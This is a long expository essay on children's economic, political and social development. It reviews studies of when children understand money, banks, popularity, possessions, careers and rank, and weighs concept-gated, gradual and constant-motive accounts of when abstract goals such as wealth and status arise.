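Children take even longer to understand banks. In 1981 the psychologist Gustav Jahoda asked 12-, 14- and 16-year-olds whether people get back more than they deposit in a bank, and whether they repay more than they borrow. Most understood how a shop makes a profit, but only a quarter of the 14- and 16-year-olds understood how a bank does. When the psychologist Sik Hung Ng repeated the study, children in Hong Kong understood bank profit at ten, about two years earlier than children in New Zealand. Experience of trading may explain some of these differences. Jahoda found that children in Zimbabwe, many of whom helped their families to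 trade, understood shop profit early. Lessons can help too, although *The development of economic notions* (Berti and De Beni, 1986) reports that third-graders who had learned how a shop makes a profit did not apply the idea to a factory.

It isn't obvious how much of this Ruth would need to understand to want to be rich. Kincsesné Vajda reports that only 7% of a group of 11- and 12-year-olds understood profit in shops, but 69% mentioned profit as a motive for starting a factory. So children can know that people want to make money without knowing how they make it. Many adults who want to be rich couldn't explain how a bank makes a profit. The 7% figure fits badly with the claim that children understand shop profit at ten or eleven, which suggests that the ages researchers find depend a good deal on whom they ask and how.

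### What it is to be rich

King and colleagues divide children's economic thinking into four domains, ordered from concrete to abstract: money as currency, wealth as something people have, wealth as part of the child's own identity, and wealth as a source of inequality in society. Children start on later domains before they finish earlier ones. At the age when many of them think a hundred pennies are worth more than a dollar, they can already match rich people with big houses and fancy cars, and poor people with smaller houses and simpler cars.

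So at four, Ruth could want to be like the people in the big houses, especially since young children tend to prefer rich playmates, but she may only want the house. To want wealth for herself, she would presumably also need some idea of whether her family has more or less than others, and of how that could change.

Researchers test the first idea by showing children a picture of a ladder, with the best-off families at the top, and asking where their own family belongs. Until they are about ten, children tend to put their families high up, whatever their parents earn. King and colleagues point out that the task may not reveal everything younger children know. Primary school children think it is possible to get richer. Younger ones suggest getting a job, but also charity or simply asking for money, while older ones talk more about working harder, saving and getting an education. This evidence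 suggests that few children have an adult kind of ambition to be rich much before ten, although they have parts of the idea at four.

These ages may not hold for all children. King and colleagues warn that many of the studies are small, and that many include only American children and overrepresent white children from middle- and upper-income families. Most of the research is about coins and notes, and King and colleagues leave open whether children learn about electronic money in the same way.

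*Naïve Economic Theories in Italian Primary School Children* (2026) reports group discussions among 200 children aged 6 to 10 in northern Italy. The children showed an early grasp of digital money, cards and cryptocurrencies. Rural children connected money with ethical and communal values, while urban children talked more about success and consumption. Children may therefore learn what money is for from the people around them, as theories of internalization predict.

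Digital money could also help to test whether collecting coins is a necessary step towards wanting wealth. Suppose that Ruth's younger cousin grows up in a home where everyone pays by phone, never collects a coin, and at twenty still wants to be rich. Collecting coins could not then be necessary, although the cousin might have had another proxy, such as watching a number go up on a screen.

### Governing an island

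Children's understanding of politics is harder to test than their understanding of coins, because a child can repeat an adult's political opinion without understanding it. The American psychologists Joseph Adelson and Robert O'Neil avoided this problem by asking young people to imagine that a thousand people had moved to an island and needed a government. *Growth of Political Ideas in Adolescence* (1966) reports their interviews with 120 pupils in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who were 11, 13, 15 or 18 years old. Each interview lasted an hour or more and covered topics such as the limits of authority, the purpose of laws and the ideal society.

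Eleven-year-olds tended to talk about the government as if it were a person, calling it "he" or "she", and to judge it by what it does to individuals. They mostly thought of it as stopping people from doing things, while thirteen-year-olds put more stress on the good it does. When asked about a law requiring all children to stay in school until 16, older pupils were more likely to support it and were more aware of what education does for the community as well as for the pupil.

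At about fifteen, pupils began to consider the long-term effects of a decision and to decide particular cases from general principles, such as individual rights. A pupil who reasons from a principle can object to a law even if it makes everyone better off, which is close to having an abstract political goal.

Adelson and Beall (1970), in *Adolescent Perspectives on Law and Government*, describe adolescents as moving from a dim and incomplete idea of politics at 11 to a stable, coherent one at 18, when many have also committed themselves to a philosophy of government. Adelson (1971), in *The Political Imagination of the Young Adolescent*, drew on interviews with 450 adolescents in the United States, Britain and West Germany and found that the main shift begins at 12 or 13 and is complete by 15 or 16. Adolescents also become much less authoritarian over the same period. The researchers interviewed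 about 50 of them at 13, 15 and 18, so at least some of the evidence comes from following the same people.

These ages fit Piaget and Inhelder's claim that feelings about social ideals begin at about thirteen to fifteen. But Adelson found that age mattered a great deal and intelligence mattered little. If better reasoning were producing the new political ideas, we might expect more intelligent pupils to reach them sooner. Something else that comes with age, such as more years of school or the approach of adult life, may explain much of the change. However, the Ann Arbor pupils were all of average or superior intelligence, which would have made any effect of intelligence harder to see.

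The island task may also make younger children look less capable than they are, because it requires an eleven-year-old to invent a state and discuss it with a stranger for an hour. Children show a sense of social injustice much earlier when the questions are simpler. According to King and colleagues, even preschoolers judge inequality less fair, and more important to put right, when it comes from a law that favours one group than when it comes from differences in effort. Children who make these judgements care about something that resembles justice, even if they couldn't design a just society.

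### Loyalty before ideology

Children form attachments to their country and its leaders well before they can argue from principles. *The Development of Political Attitudes in Children*, by Hess, Torney and Valsiner, describes research on 12,000 primary school pupils in eight American cities, which Robert Hess and Judith Torney first published in 1967. The pupils' political awareness began with authority figures such as fathers, policemen and the president, and moved on to more abstract ideas. Hess and Torney thought that families contributed mainly by encouraging an early attachment to country and government, and that schools taught children more about politics than families did.

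A president is easier to picture than a parliament. Sears and Levy, in *Childhood and Adult Political Development*, suggest that young children may be slow to appreciate Congress or the Supreme Court because they think in concrete terms. *The development of political attitudes among children*, a thesis based on a questionnaire, likewise describes a shift from younger pupils' reverence for the president to older pupils' favourable views of Congress and the Supreme Court.

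This reverence for the president seems to depend on the times. Dolan (2020), in *Study suggests children's assessments of the president's performance and personal character*, reports that American children no longer idealise the president as they did sixty years earlier. The reverence could be seen as a childhood proxy for a later commitment to the country's institutions, but if it is a step towards adult patriotism, many children no longer go through it.

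The political scientists Matthew Tyler and Shanto Iyengar found that American teenagers have become more polarized and distrust the opposing party much more than teenagers did in 1980. In 2024, the CNN programme AC 360 worked with Iyengar and the psychologist Asheley Landrum to interview fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, in politically contrasting districts. Deseret News (2024) warned that interviews with so few children support almost no definite conclusions, but thought they did show how far children adopt the hostilities of their parents and of society.

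Suppose that at ten Ruth hates the party her parents hate, and at twenty she is a committed campaigner for lower taxes. Her early loyalty could have helped cause the later goal by affecting whose arguments she listened to. But it would not have determined what that goal was, since a ten-year-old could be just as loyal to a party that wanted higher taxes.

If her party changed its position on taxes, her reaction would make it clearer what she wants at twenty. If she changes her mind too, she probably wants her side to win. She could have wanted that at ten, just as she could have wanted her football team to win, so her political goal would be less abstract than it looked. This would fit the gradual account, or the constant-motive account if she has always wanted her own group to win. If she leaves the party because she still wants lower taxes, she has a goal that was not part of her loyalty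 at ten.

Children's politics also reflect more than their parents' loyalties. Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk (2026) surveyed 10- to 12-year-olds and found that their priorities among values strongly predicted their political preferences. One dimension of those priorities still predicted the preferences after the researchers adjusted for the parents' values and politics. So some children seem to connect politics with things they care about several years before the age at which Adelson's adolescents could reason from principles. This is evidence against a strict version of the concept-gated account, in which children can't form political commitments before they have an ideology. The survey didn't follow the children as they grew up, so it doesn't show whether their preferences last.

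### Knowing, saying and wanting

Children may understand things they can't yet explain. Webley, Levine and Lewis (1991) set up a play economy in which children could save, and then asked them about it. Older children saved more successfully and understood saving better, but some younger children had sensible strategies of their own. Children's answers can also suggest more understanding than they have. Becker notes that the children in Strauss's study sometimes used words they didn't yet fully understand. A six-year-old who has never wondered where a bank gets its money will often come up with an answer if an adult asks, and the interviewer may then record it as a belief.

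Experiments sometimes find that children understand things no earlier than interviews suggest. The psychologist Alexander Noyes and colleagues tested whether children know that money works because of institutions, whereas a hammer works because of its physical properties. Noyes told the Yale Daily News that children don't robustly understand this until they are eight or nine. The children in Strauss's study could describe money passing from customer to shopkeeper to maker at a younger age.

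The boundaries between stages depend partly on scoring. Strauss and Schuessler noted that moving a single cut-off by one place could create an extra stage in one group. A child who takes a hundred pennies instead of a dollar is also not necessarily making a mistake, since they are worth the same. The child may just like pennies, so an interviewer has to ask for the reason.

Strauss thought that people forget their earlier ideas once they have better ones, so adults may not remember what coins meant to them when they were small. At twenty, Ruth might sincerely say that she had collected coins because she wanted to be rich, having forgotten that she once thought a nickel had pennies inside.

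Knowing exactly what children understand would not be enough to know what they want. Strauss and Schuessler warned against attributing adult motives to children who lack the concepts those motives require. Their warning is a good reason to doubt that Ruth wanted wealth at four, but it doesn't rule out the constant-motive account.

Grunberg and Anthony (1980), in *Monetary Awareness in Children*, measured interest in money and understanding of it in 134 children aged 3 to 11. They gauged interest with a memory task and by asking children to choose a favourite item. To gauge understanding, they offered a choice between a hundred pennies and a dollar bill and judged the reasons children gave for choosing. Both interest and understanding rose markedly between the ages of five and seven.

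The concept-gated account predicts this pattern, but so does learning from reward, since children of that age are also getting more chances to buy things. A better test would compare children of the same age with similar experience of spending, to find out whether those who understood what a dollar was worth were also the most interested in money.

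## What children of different ages say they want

A child can understand money without wanting much of it, so to find out when children start to want wealth, status or a career, researchers have asked children of different ages what they want or expect. If the concept-gated account is right, few children should choose an abstract goal before they have the concept, and many should choose it soon afterwards.

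Other things also change at about the age when children acquire these concepts. Between ten and fourteen, most children go through puberty, and many move from a small school where they were the oldest to a large one where they are the youngest. If Ruth starts to care about status at eleven, it may be because she has just understood what status is, but it may also be because of puberty or because she has just met two hundred strangers at a new school.

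### Popularity

Psychologists who study children's peer groups use "popularity" to mean a reputation for prominence and power. Classmates can agree that a girl is popular in this sense even if most of them dislike her.

The psychologists Kathryn LaFontana and Antonius Cillessen gave ten dilemmas to 1,013 people aged 6 to 22 for *Developmental Changes in the Priority of Perceived Status in Childhood and Adolescence* (2010). Each dilemma was a choice between popularity and something else, such as friendship or obeying a rule.

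Research cited in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* found that the priority people give to status peaks in early adolescence. The paper cites this research for the idea that, as adolescents get older, keeping good friends may come to matter more to them than status.

LaFontana and Cillessen adapted the stories to people's ages, which made them easier to imagine but harder to compare. Suppose a six-year-old had to disobey her teacher to join the popular children's game, while a college student had to drink under age to fit in at a party. The student may choose the party because hardly anyone she knows respects the drinking rule, even if she cares no more about status than the six-year-old does. Giving everyone the same story wouldn't solve this, because a six-year-old and a student would understand it differently. With any story, fewer people may choose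 status either because they want it less or because they care more about the alternative, such as a friendship.

Other researchers have asked students directly how important it is to them to be popular. *The Trajectory of Popularity Goal During the Transition to Middle School* (Dawes and Xie, 2017) followed 401 students from the spring of fifth grade to the spring of seventh grade, measuring this goal five times. Being popular became more important to the students after they moved to middle school, between fifth and sixth grade, and then less important over the next two school years. In *Bidirectional Associations between Popularity, Popularity Goal, and Aggression* (2020), 839 Dutch adolescents rated the importance of being popular in their class from −3 to +3. The average was within a tenth of a point of zero in each of grades 7, 8 and 9. The rise at about eleven fits the early peak that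 LaFontana and Cillessen found, and the Dutch averages show no sign of another rise at thirteen or fourteen.

However, children care about their standing before middle school. *Social goals, social behavior, and social status in middle childhood* (Rodkin, Ryan et al., 2013) followed 980 children in grades 3 to 5 over a school year. The children's answers already reflected three distinct kinds of social goal: getting better at friendship, showing others that they were doing well socially, and avoiding looking like a failure. Children who were keen to show that they were doing well tended to be rated as more aggressive by their teachers and to become more popular during the year. The pattern was the same in all three grades. So some eight-year-olds pursue something like status, although they may only want their classmates' attention and praise.

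Of the three possible causes, a change of school fits the bump in sixth grade best. Students don't lose the concept of popularity or stop going through puberty during seventh grade, so neither would explain why the goal became less important. A new school would explain it, because students have to establish themselves among strangers and can relax once they know their status. The Dutch boys and girls also rated popularity about equally in every grade, even though girls tend to enter puberty earlier. This is only weak evidence against puberty as the cause, since most of both sexes would have started it by thirteen.

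Students also seem to learn to want popularity by having it. In the Dutch study, students who were popular in seventh grade attached more importance to popularity in eighth grade, but attaching importance to it did not predict becoming more popular. This is what learning from reward predicts, since popular students get attention and other benefits that other students don't. If Ruth becomes popular at twelve without trying to, because she is good at football, she may badly want to stay popular at thirteen. This would help explain why some students want status more than others, but not how any of them came to understand what status is.

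Evidence is mixed on whether students follow popular classmates most closely at the age when they most want to be popular. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* cites one study that found no change in susceptibility to popular peers between ages 11 and 18, and others that found it emerged only after early adolescence.

### Possessions

Small children grab toys and sweets from shop shelves, beg for them and whine. Chaplin and John (2007), in *Growing up in a Material World*, argue that young children usually want such things for their own sake, whereas materialistic people value possessions as a way to be happy or show who they are. A child who wants trainers because of what her classmates will think needs to know that possessions can stand for things like prestige. According to the studies Chaplin and John review, children understand this by about ten or eleven.

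Chaplin and John needed a task that would mean the same thing to children and teenagers, so they asked 150 young people in St. Paul, Minnesota, to make a collage answering the question "What makes me happy?" Participants chose labels and pictures from five boards covering hobbies, people, sports, achievements and material things, and could also make their own labels. The material things included money, new clothes, stuffed animals and a nice car. The researchers counted the material things on each collage and measured self-esteem by having participants sort cards with statements such as "I feel good about myself".

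The twelve- and thirteen-year-olds chose the most material things and had the lowest self-esteem. All three age groups put about the same number of items on their collages, so material things made up about 14% of the youngest group's collages, 23% of the middle group's and 19% of the oldest group's. When participants had to throw away half their items, the middle group again kept more material things than the others. One earlier study found that materialism rose steadily from age 7 to 16, but another found no difference between children aged 9 to 11 and those aged 12 to 14.

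Chaplin and John propose that children lose confidence as they enter adolescence and use possessions to make up for it. As their self-esteem recovers, they rely on possessions less and find other ways to feel good about themselves, such as choosing their own friends. Chaplin and John tested this in an experiment with 105 young people in Illinois. Each participant got a paper plate with eight compliments from classmates and instructors. One group read theirs before making a collage, while sitting near five other plates that the experimenter had made up, each with only three compliments. The other group got their plates after finishing their collages.

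| Age | Minnesota: self-esteem (1 to 4) | Minnesota: material things | Illinois: material things, plate afterwards | Illinois: material things, plate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 3.34 | 3.62 | 4.30 | 3.27 |
| 12–13 | 3.00 | 6.72 | 8.00 | 2.93 |
| 16–18 | 3.24 | 5.26 | 5.70 | 2.33 |

Twelve- and thirteen-year-olds who read compliments first chose about 3 material things, compared with 8 in the other group, and the differences between the ages disappeared. This is a large effect for such a small intervention. But the compliments group had only 15 people of each age, and the researchers tested all of them before the other group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone who has just read kind remarks from her friends might also put more friends on her collage because she is thinking about them, leaving less room for clothes and cars.

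The Minnesota results suggest a smaller role for self-esteem. The age difference between the younger two groups had a standardised coefficient of 0.47, which fell only to 0.40 when Chaplin and John controlled for self-esteem. So self-esteem accounted for about 15% of the rise in materialism. They call self-esteem a "perfect" mediator of the later decline because the remaining age difference was no longer statistically significant. That can easily happen in a sample of 100, and the coefficient shrank only from 0.26 to 0.18.

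The experiment also bears on the constant-motive account, because participants could see that they had more compliments than anyone else at the table. Suppose Ruth, aged twelve, wants expensive trainers because she wants to rank above her classmates. The trainers would then be a new means of satisfying an older wish, and learning that she already ranks above her classmates might make the trainers less appealing, at least briefly. But the same result would follow if she wanted reassurance and didn't care about rank. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving her eight compliments and letting her see that everyone else had eight too.

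Children understand what possessions symbolise by ten or eleven and choose the most possessions at twelve or thirteen, so the rise in materialism roughly matches the arrival of the concept. The concept doesn't explain the later decline, because a seventeen-year-old still knows what an expensive car implies about its owner. At most, the concept makes this kind of wanting possible, and something else determines how strong it is. Chaplin and John mention both puberty, which makes children self-conscious about their bodies, and junior high school, where they are the youngest and least important. Either could lower self-esteem, and Chaplin and John didn't separate the two.

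UIC's *Best gift for impoverished teens?* describes later research, led by Chaplin at the University of Illinois at Chicago, that compared poor and better-off children. At 8 to 10, the two groups attached about equal importance to money, but at 11 to 13 the poor children were more materialistic, and the gap remained in late adolescence. Puberty alone can't explain this, since rich children go through it too. King and colleagues reported that young children place their own families near the top of the ladder whatever their parents earn, and the gap appears soon after the age at which they stop. A poor child of eleven may want money more because she has realised that she has less of it than others. Chaplin's team attributes the gap to lower self-esteem, and both explanations could be right, because the realisation could lower her self-esteem.

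The collage score counts a stuffed animal and a pile of money as one material item each, but a child can want a stuffed animal without any concept of wealth. Chaplin and John asked participants why they had chosen their items, but they used the answers to check which items were material, and the score doesn't distinguish a child who wants money to buy sweets from one who wants to be rich. The collages show when young people think most about possessions, which may be earlier or later than when they first want wealth itself.

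### Careers

Children can say what they want to be long before they know what most jobs involve. Gottfredson argues in *Circumscription and Compromise* that they choose mainly by elimination. As they become able to notice new differences between jobs, they rule out those that seem wrong for someone like them.

| Age | What the child has to be able to think about | What the child rules out |
|---|---|---|
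| 3–5 | Size and power: adults are big and strong, and have jobs | Being an animal or a fantasy character |
| 6–8 | Sex roles, understood as a simple either-or and judged by visible things such as clothes | Jobs for the other sex |
| 9–13 | Social value: which jobs rank higher, and what it takes to get them | Jobs that are too lowly, and jobs that seem out of reach |
| 14 and over | The inner self: one's own interests, abilities and values | Fields of work that don't suit them |

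The later stages require more advanced thinking. Young primary school children compare jobs along only one dimension. *Circumscription and Compromise Theory of Career Development* (Gottfredson, 2012) describes children in the next stage as able to think in two dimensions, so they can place a job by its prestige as well as by whether men or women do it. The last stage takes considerable abstract thought because interests and values are not visible.

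Gottfredson's theory is concept-gated in one respect, since Ruth can't reject a job as too lowly until she has some idea of social rank. But in this theory a new concept mostly rules jobs out. Ruth might want to drive a lorry at five, drop the idea at seven because she thinks lorry drivers are men, and drop hairdressing at eleven because her parents would be disappointed. If she wants to be a vet at sixteen, that may be partly because it is one of the few jobs she hasn't ruled out. Gottfredson adds that inherited differences incline people towards some activities from the start, which is closer to the constant-motive account.

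The boldest claim of Gottfredson's theory is that the options children rule out between nine and thirteen tend to stay ruled out unless something challenges the decision. In her 2012 talk, she described occupational choice as "mostly complete before adolescence", though she thought guidance could reopen discarded options. The exception makes the claim hard to test, because if someone who ruled out lorry driving as a child returns to it at twenty, a defender of the theory can always say that something must have challenged the decision.

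*Lessons from a Ten-Year Career Development Study* (Helwig, 2006) describes one of the few studies long enough to test the theory on the same children. The counselling psychologist Andrew Helwig interviewed pupils every two years from second to twelfth grade, when 103 remained. They came from a middle-class American suburb, and 86% were white.

Some of the results are what Gottfredson would expect. In second and fourth grade, boys wanted men's jobs and girls wanted women's jobs. By eighth grade, 96% of the students wanted professional, technical or managerial jobs, which Helwig counts as having high social value. The share fell to 81% in high school, when Gottfredson would expect students to pay more attention to what suits them personally.

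Other results fit the theory less well. In middle school, girls generally switched from wanting women's jobs to wanting men's jobs, which typically have more prestige. Helwig considers this consistent with the theory, because girls of that age are in the stage when prestige matters. But according to the theory, the same girls should have ruled out men's jobs between six and eight. Gottfredson also predicts that people who have to compromise will give up prestige before they accept a job that conflicts with their idea of their own sex. These girls had apparently done the opposite. Perhaps their ideas of what a woman can do had changed, or perhaps girls had never ruled out men's jobs as firmly as the theory assumes.

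Boys also kept improbable ambitions for longer than the theory suggests. Helwig counted a job as a fantasy if it was almost mythical, like princess or Wonder Woman, or if very few people get it, like professional athlete or television personality. In second grade, 29% of boys and 10% of girls named such a job, and in fourth grade 42% and 13% did. According to Helwig's *A test of Gottfredson’s theory using a ten-year longitudinal study*, about 40% of boys and up to 20% of girls still had fantasy ambitions through eighth grade. In Gottfredson's theory, however, children rule out jobs that seem out of reach between the ages of nine and thirteen. The boys may have overestimated how good they were at football, in which case professional sport wouldn't have seemed out of reach to them.

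In twelfth grade, 56% of the students named an ambition they had never mentioned in the previous ten years. Helwig infers that students don't know or care enough to make a serious choice until near the end of high school. This need not contradict Gottfredson, because a job can be new to a student and still be one the student never ruled out. If Ruth has always kept open the better-paid jobs that women do, she could move from nurse to physiotherapist without reconsidering any job she had ruled out. To check this, one would have to compare each new ambition with the jobs that student had rejected earlier, and half an hour every two years is not much time to find out what those were.

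The 56% also seems to count against the gradual account, but Helwig reports another result that supports it. He sorted the jobs using a scheme by the psychologist John Holland, which groups occupations by the kind of work and the kind of person it suits. The kinds of job students named were generally consistent over the years, although many students named very different kinds. A boy who wanted to repair cars at eight and to be an engineer at eighteen would have a new ambition but might still like the same sort of work. That liking could be a childhood proxy that partly determined the content of his later goal, even though he had never mentioned engineering.

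The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, regularly asks fifteen-year-olds what job they expect to have at about thirty, as part of PISA, its large survey of school performance. Its report *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation* (2025) found that in 2022, on average, 50% of girls and 44% of boys expected one of the ten most popular jobs for their sex. Among students who named a job, 58% expected to be professionals, such as doctors, teachers or engineers. In England, three times as many students expected this as there were professional jobs.

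Half of all girls choose from the same ten jobs, which may be because they have ruled out most of the alternatives or because they have never heard of them. Sex roles appear to influence children's choices, though this influence seems to be weakening. Three jobs were in the top ten for both girls and boys in 2000, and five were in 2022. Students from the most advantaged quarter of families were especially likely to expect to enter a profession, at 72%. This fits Gottfredson's view that children learn which jobs are acceptable from their own social circle.

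The OECD classified 39% of fifteen-year-olds as uncertain about their future job because they left the question blank or gave an answer too vague to count as an occupation. More than three-quarters of this group had written down a parent's job, so most weren't simply skipping questions that required writing. Presumably nearly all of them know what a career is, so having the concept evidently isn't enough to give someone a definite career goal. They may still want a good career of some kind, which a question about a particular job wouldn't reveal. Most young people who do name a job don't end up in that exact job.

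High-status ambitions rise by eighth grade, the age at which Gottfredson thinks children grasp prestige. Puberty seems unlikely to make anyone want a particular job, such as accounting, although it might make people care more about impressing others. The later decline coincides with more serious conversations with parents and with first jobs, which 62% of Helwig's tenth-graders and 94% of his twelfth-graders had. But a child who wants a prestigious job may not want it for its prestige. Ruth at thirteen might still want to be a vet if vets became as poorly paid and as little admired as dog walkers, because she likes animals.

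### Why age trends can't decide

An average can rise smoothly even if no child changes gradually. Suppose that children acquire the concept of status at different ages, and that each one starts to want status the next day. If another tenth of them acquire the concept every year from age eight to thirteen, the share who want status will rise steadily from 10% to 60%. A researcher who measured only the average might take this rise as evidence for the gradual account. Conversely, a goal that each child has built up over years may seem to appear suddenly if the researcher records it only once it is strong enough for the child to choose it over another goal, as in a dilemma.

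Comparing people of different ages at one time also mixes up the effects of age and birth year. Chaplin and John's seventeen-year-olds were children in a different decade from their eight-year-olds, and may have seen different advertisements and played with different toys. Children born less than a decade apart can give different answers at the same age. According to the OECD, the share of fifteen-year-olds without a clear job expectation doubled in less than a decade, though they presumably understood what a job is as well as before. Helwig avoided this problem by following the same students over time, as did Dawes and Xie. But Dawes and Xie's students were also getting older as they changed schools, so the study can't show that the new school made them want popularity.

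A better comparison would involve students of the same age, only some of whom change schools. *Changes in behavioral correlates of social status during early adolescence* (2021) followed 542 students, about half of whom changed schools, through grades 6, 7 and 8. It examined which kinds of behaviour went with high status, but a researcher could use the same design to ask how much students wanted status. If status became more important only to those who changed schools, the new school would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare classmates who had started puberty with those who hadn't.

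Chaplin and John relied on other studies for the age at which children understand the symbolic meaning of possessions, rather than testing each child, so they can't show that the twelve-year-olds who understood it best were the ones who filled their collages with clothes and cars. Even if they were, wanting clothes and cars might have led them to pay attention to what these meant. Ruth could have learned which trainers confer status because she already cared what the girls who wore them thought of her.

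## Experiments on what young children want before they understand

Ruth may have cared what the admired girls thought of her before she had any idea what status is. Psychologists look for motives that come before the concept by testing children too young to have it, including some who can't yet talk. They can't ask a baby what it wants, so they record where it looks, which puppet it reaches for or how many stickers it keeps, and try to infer its motives from that.

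These results do not show that young children want high rank for themselves. At one, Ruth might expect her big brother to win any fight over a toy truck. At two, she might rather play with him than with the cousin who always loses. She could do both without ever wanting other children to give way to her. Recognising rank and preferring high-ranking people are different from wanting rank, and only wanting it could be an early form of an adult's ambition for status.

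### Who gives way to whom

Infants seem to recognise something like rank before their first birthday. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) describes five experiments with 144 infants. The infants watched animations of two blocks, one large and one small, each with an eye and a mouth. First, each block crossed a platform alone, starting from opposite sides. Then both set off at once, met in the middle, and kept bumping into each other and backing away. Finally, one block bowed down and slid out of the way, and the other continued to the far side. The researchers timed how long the infants kept looking once the picture froze, because infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect.

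| Age | Looking time when the large block gave way | Looking time when the small block gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 9 months | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 10 months | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

Each age group had only 16 infants. The differences at 8 and 9 months were too small to rule out chance, and the one at 10 months was only just statistically significant. But a separate group of 11- to 16-month-olds looked for 20 seconds when the large block gave way and 12 seconds when the small one did.

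A large block falling over might be more eye-catching than a small one. To check this, the researchers showed other infants the same bow without a conflict, with the block either alone on the platform or behind the other block's back. These infants looked about equally long whichever block bowed, so infants in the main experiments were probably reacting to which block won.

Thomsen notes that infants may have learned from watching older siblings that the bigger child usually gets the toy. To apply that lesson to two blocks on a screen, they would still have to recognize that the blocks have conflicting goals. The experiments show that infants expect the smaller rival to yield, but not that infants want to be the larger one.

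If infants have some idea of dominance at ten months, a defender of the concept-gated account can't say that older children lack status goals because they have no idea of rank. The missing concept would have to be closer to adult status, which depends on what many people think of someone. Children seem to add to their idea of rank over several years. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* cites research in which three-year-olds judged who ranked higher by who made the decisions, who was older and who had more. Children didn't also use posture and gaze until they were five or six.

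### Liking the winner

Thomas, Abramyan and colleagues (2016), in *Preferring the Mighty to the Meek*, used puppets to test whether toddlers like winners. Two puppets of equal width blocked each other on a stage until one bowed and moved aside. An experimenter who didn't know which puppet had won then held out both and asked, "Which one do you like?" Of 22 children aged 21 to 31 months, 18 reached for the winner. When the puppets made similar movements without blocking each other, 11 of 21 children chose the one that had crossed the stage, about what we would expect by chance.

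The preference may be weaker than these numbers suggest. Another six children in the first experiment took both puppets or neither, so 18 of the 28 who got a choice picked the winner alone.

The same lab's *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* describes seven experiments with toddlers of the same age. When one puppet won because the other yielded, 20 of 23 toddlers reached for the winner. When the winner knocked the other puppet down, 18 of 22 reached for the loser. So toddlers don't simply like whoever gets their way. If Ruth at two admired power for its own sake, the puppet that won by force should have appealed to her at least as much as the one whose rival yielded.

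Thomas and colleagues suggest that toddlers may want a powerful ally, as macaques do, or may expect high-ranking individuals to guide and protect them, as their parents usually have. Toddlers could have either reason for staying close to someone of high rank without wanting high rank themselves.

### Paying to be ahead

Toddlers in day care are assertive with lower-ranking children and defer to higher-ranking ones, according to research that Thomas and colleagues cite. But a toddler who grabs a truck may only want the truck. To show that a child wants to be ahead of others, an experimenter has to test whether she will give something up to be ahead.

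In a 2014 study reported by the Yale Daily News, the psychologists Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn asked children to divide valuable tokens between themselves and another child who would arrive later that day. Younger children chose seven tokens for themselves and none for the other child over eight each. Only 37% of five- and six-year-olds chose the fair option over the one that put them furthest ahead, compared with 71.6% of nine- and ten-year-olds.

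Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that young children want rank for themselves. If Ruth only wanted tokens, she would have taken eight instead of seven, and the other child wasn't there for her to impress. Peter Blake, a psychologist at Boston University, thought that only a desire for relative advantage could explain the results. Still, having more tokens than one stranger on one afternoon is very different from having a position among one's classmates. Ruth might also have learned from other games that winners get praise, and treated the task as a game in which the higher score wins.

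Younger children seem to care less about such comparisons. *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children* describes a game in which 250 children chose whether a partner got one reward or two, while they got one either way. Children aged two and a half to three and a half chose equality 52% of the time, which is close to chance, while those aged five and a half to six and a half chose it 67% of the time. In *Exploring disadvantageous inequality aversion in children*, four-year-olds preferred equality when they lost nothing by choosing it, but wouldn't give up stickers for it. Six-year-olds were more willing to give up stickers to stop a partner getting many more than they had.

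These two experiments measured whether children mind being behind, and a child could mind that without wanting to be ahead. The three-year-olds may also have failed to compare the amounts. With those reservations, children seem to start caring about how much they have relative to others between three and six, several years before popularity matters most to them.

The constant-motive account does not easily explain why most children choose the fair option by age ten. Perhaps Ruth has noticed by then that other children look down on someone who hogs the tokens, so the same wish for a high position now leads her to share. But if the wish can explain both hogging at five and sharing at ten, neither choice is strong evidence for it. Blake was wary of attributing the change to maturation and thought cultural norms were likely to matter.

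### Being watched

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested whether children behave differently when another child can see them. They gave 96 children, all close to their fifth birthday, a sheet with five symbols to cover with stickers. In one task, each child had four stickers and could finish the sheet only by stealing a star meant for a child who would come later. In the other, each child had a spare star and could keep it or leave it for the next child. The experimenter left the room, and the child was either alone or with an unfamiliar child of about six, who listened to an audiobook and watched.

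Children stole in 24% of trials when they were alone and in 4% when the other child was watching. They left the spare star in 11% of trials when alone and 28% when watched, but this difference was too small to rule out chance.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that five-year-olds care about their reputation. They doubt that the children feared punishment, because the watcher was only another child and because such fear wouldn't explain why watched children also helped more. However, a six-year-old watcher could still tell a teacher, and the helping result is the weaker of the two. Ruth could also want other children to think she is honest without wanting them to think she is important.

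Fourteen chimpanzees did similar tasks with food. They stole in 20% of trials when a high-ranking male was watching and 23% when he wasn't, and helped about equally often either way. The researchers attribute the difference between the species partly to motivation and partly to thinking. Children begin to reason about what others think of them at about five, and chimpanzees may not be able to do this. If so, a child's concern for reputation depends on a new way of thinking, as the concept-gated account predicts.

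The age at which children start to care about their reputation is uncertain. According to *Early Reputation Management*, three-year-olds were more generous after seeing a photograph of eyes, but two earlier studies that used stylised eyes found no effect on five- and eight-year-olds. *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers* cites an experiment with six- to eleven-year-olds in which only those aged nine and over contributed more to their group when people were watching.

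### Rich playmates

Young children seem to like people who have things more than wealth itself. Shutts, Brey and colleagues (2016), in *Children Use Wealth Cues to Evaluate Others*, found that four- and five-year-olds preferred children paired with signs of wealth. In a second study, four- to six-year-olds also used such signs to guess who was more competent and more popular. In a third, children aged five to nine used many different signs of wealth to judge other children and decide how to treat them.

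The preference may begin much earlier. King and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people offered closed containers to infants of 14 to 18 months. The infants tended to reach for the container from the person who had previously had more toys or cookies. Learning from reward would explain this well, since people who had cookies before are likely to have them now. Similarly, Ruth at four could want a rich friend because the friend has a trampoline.

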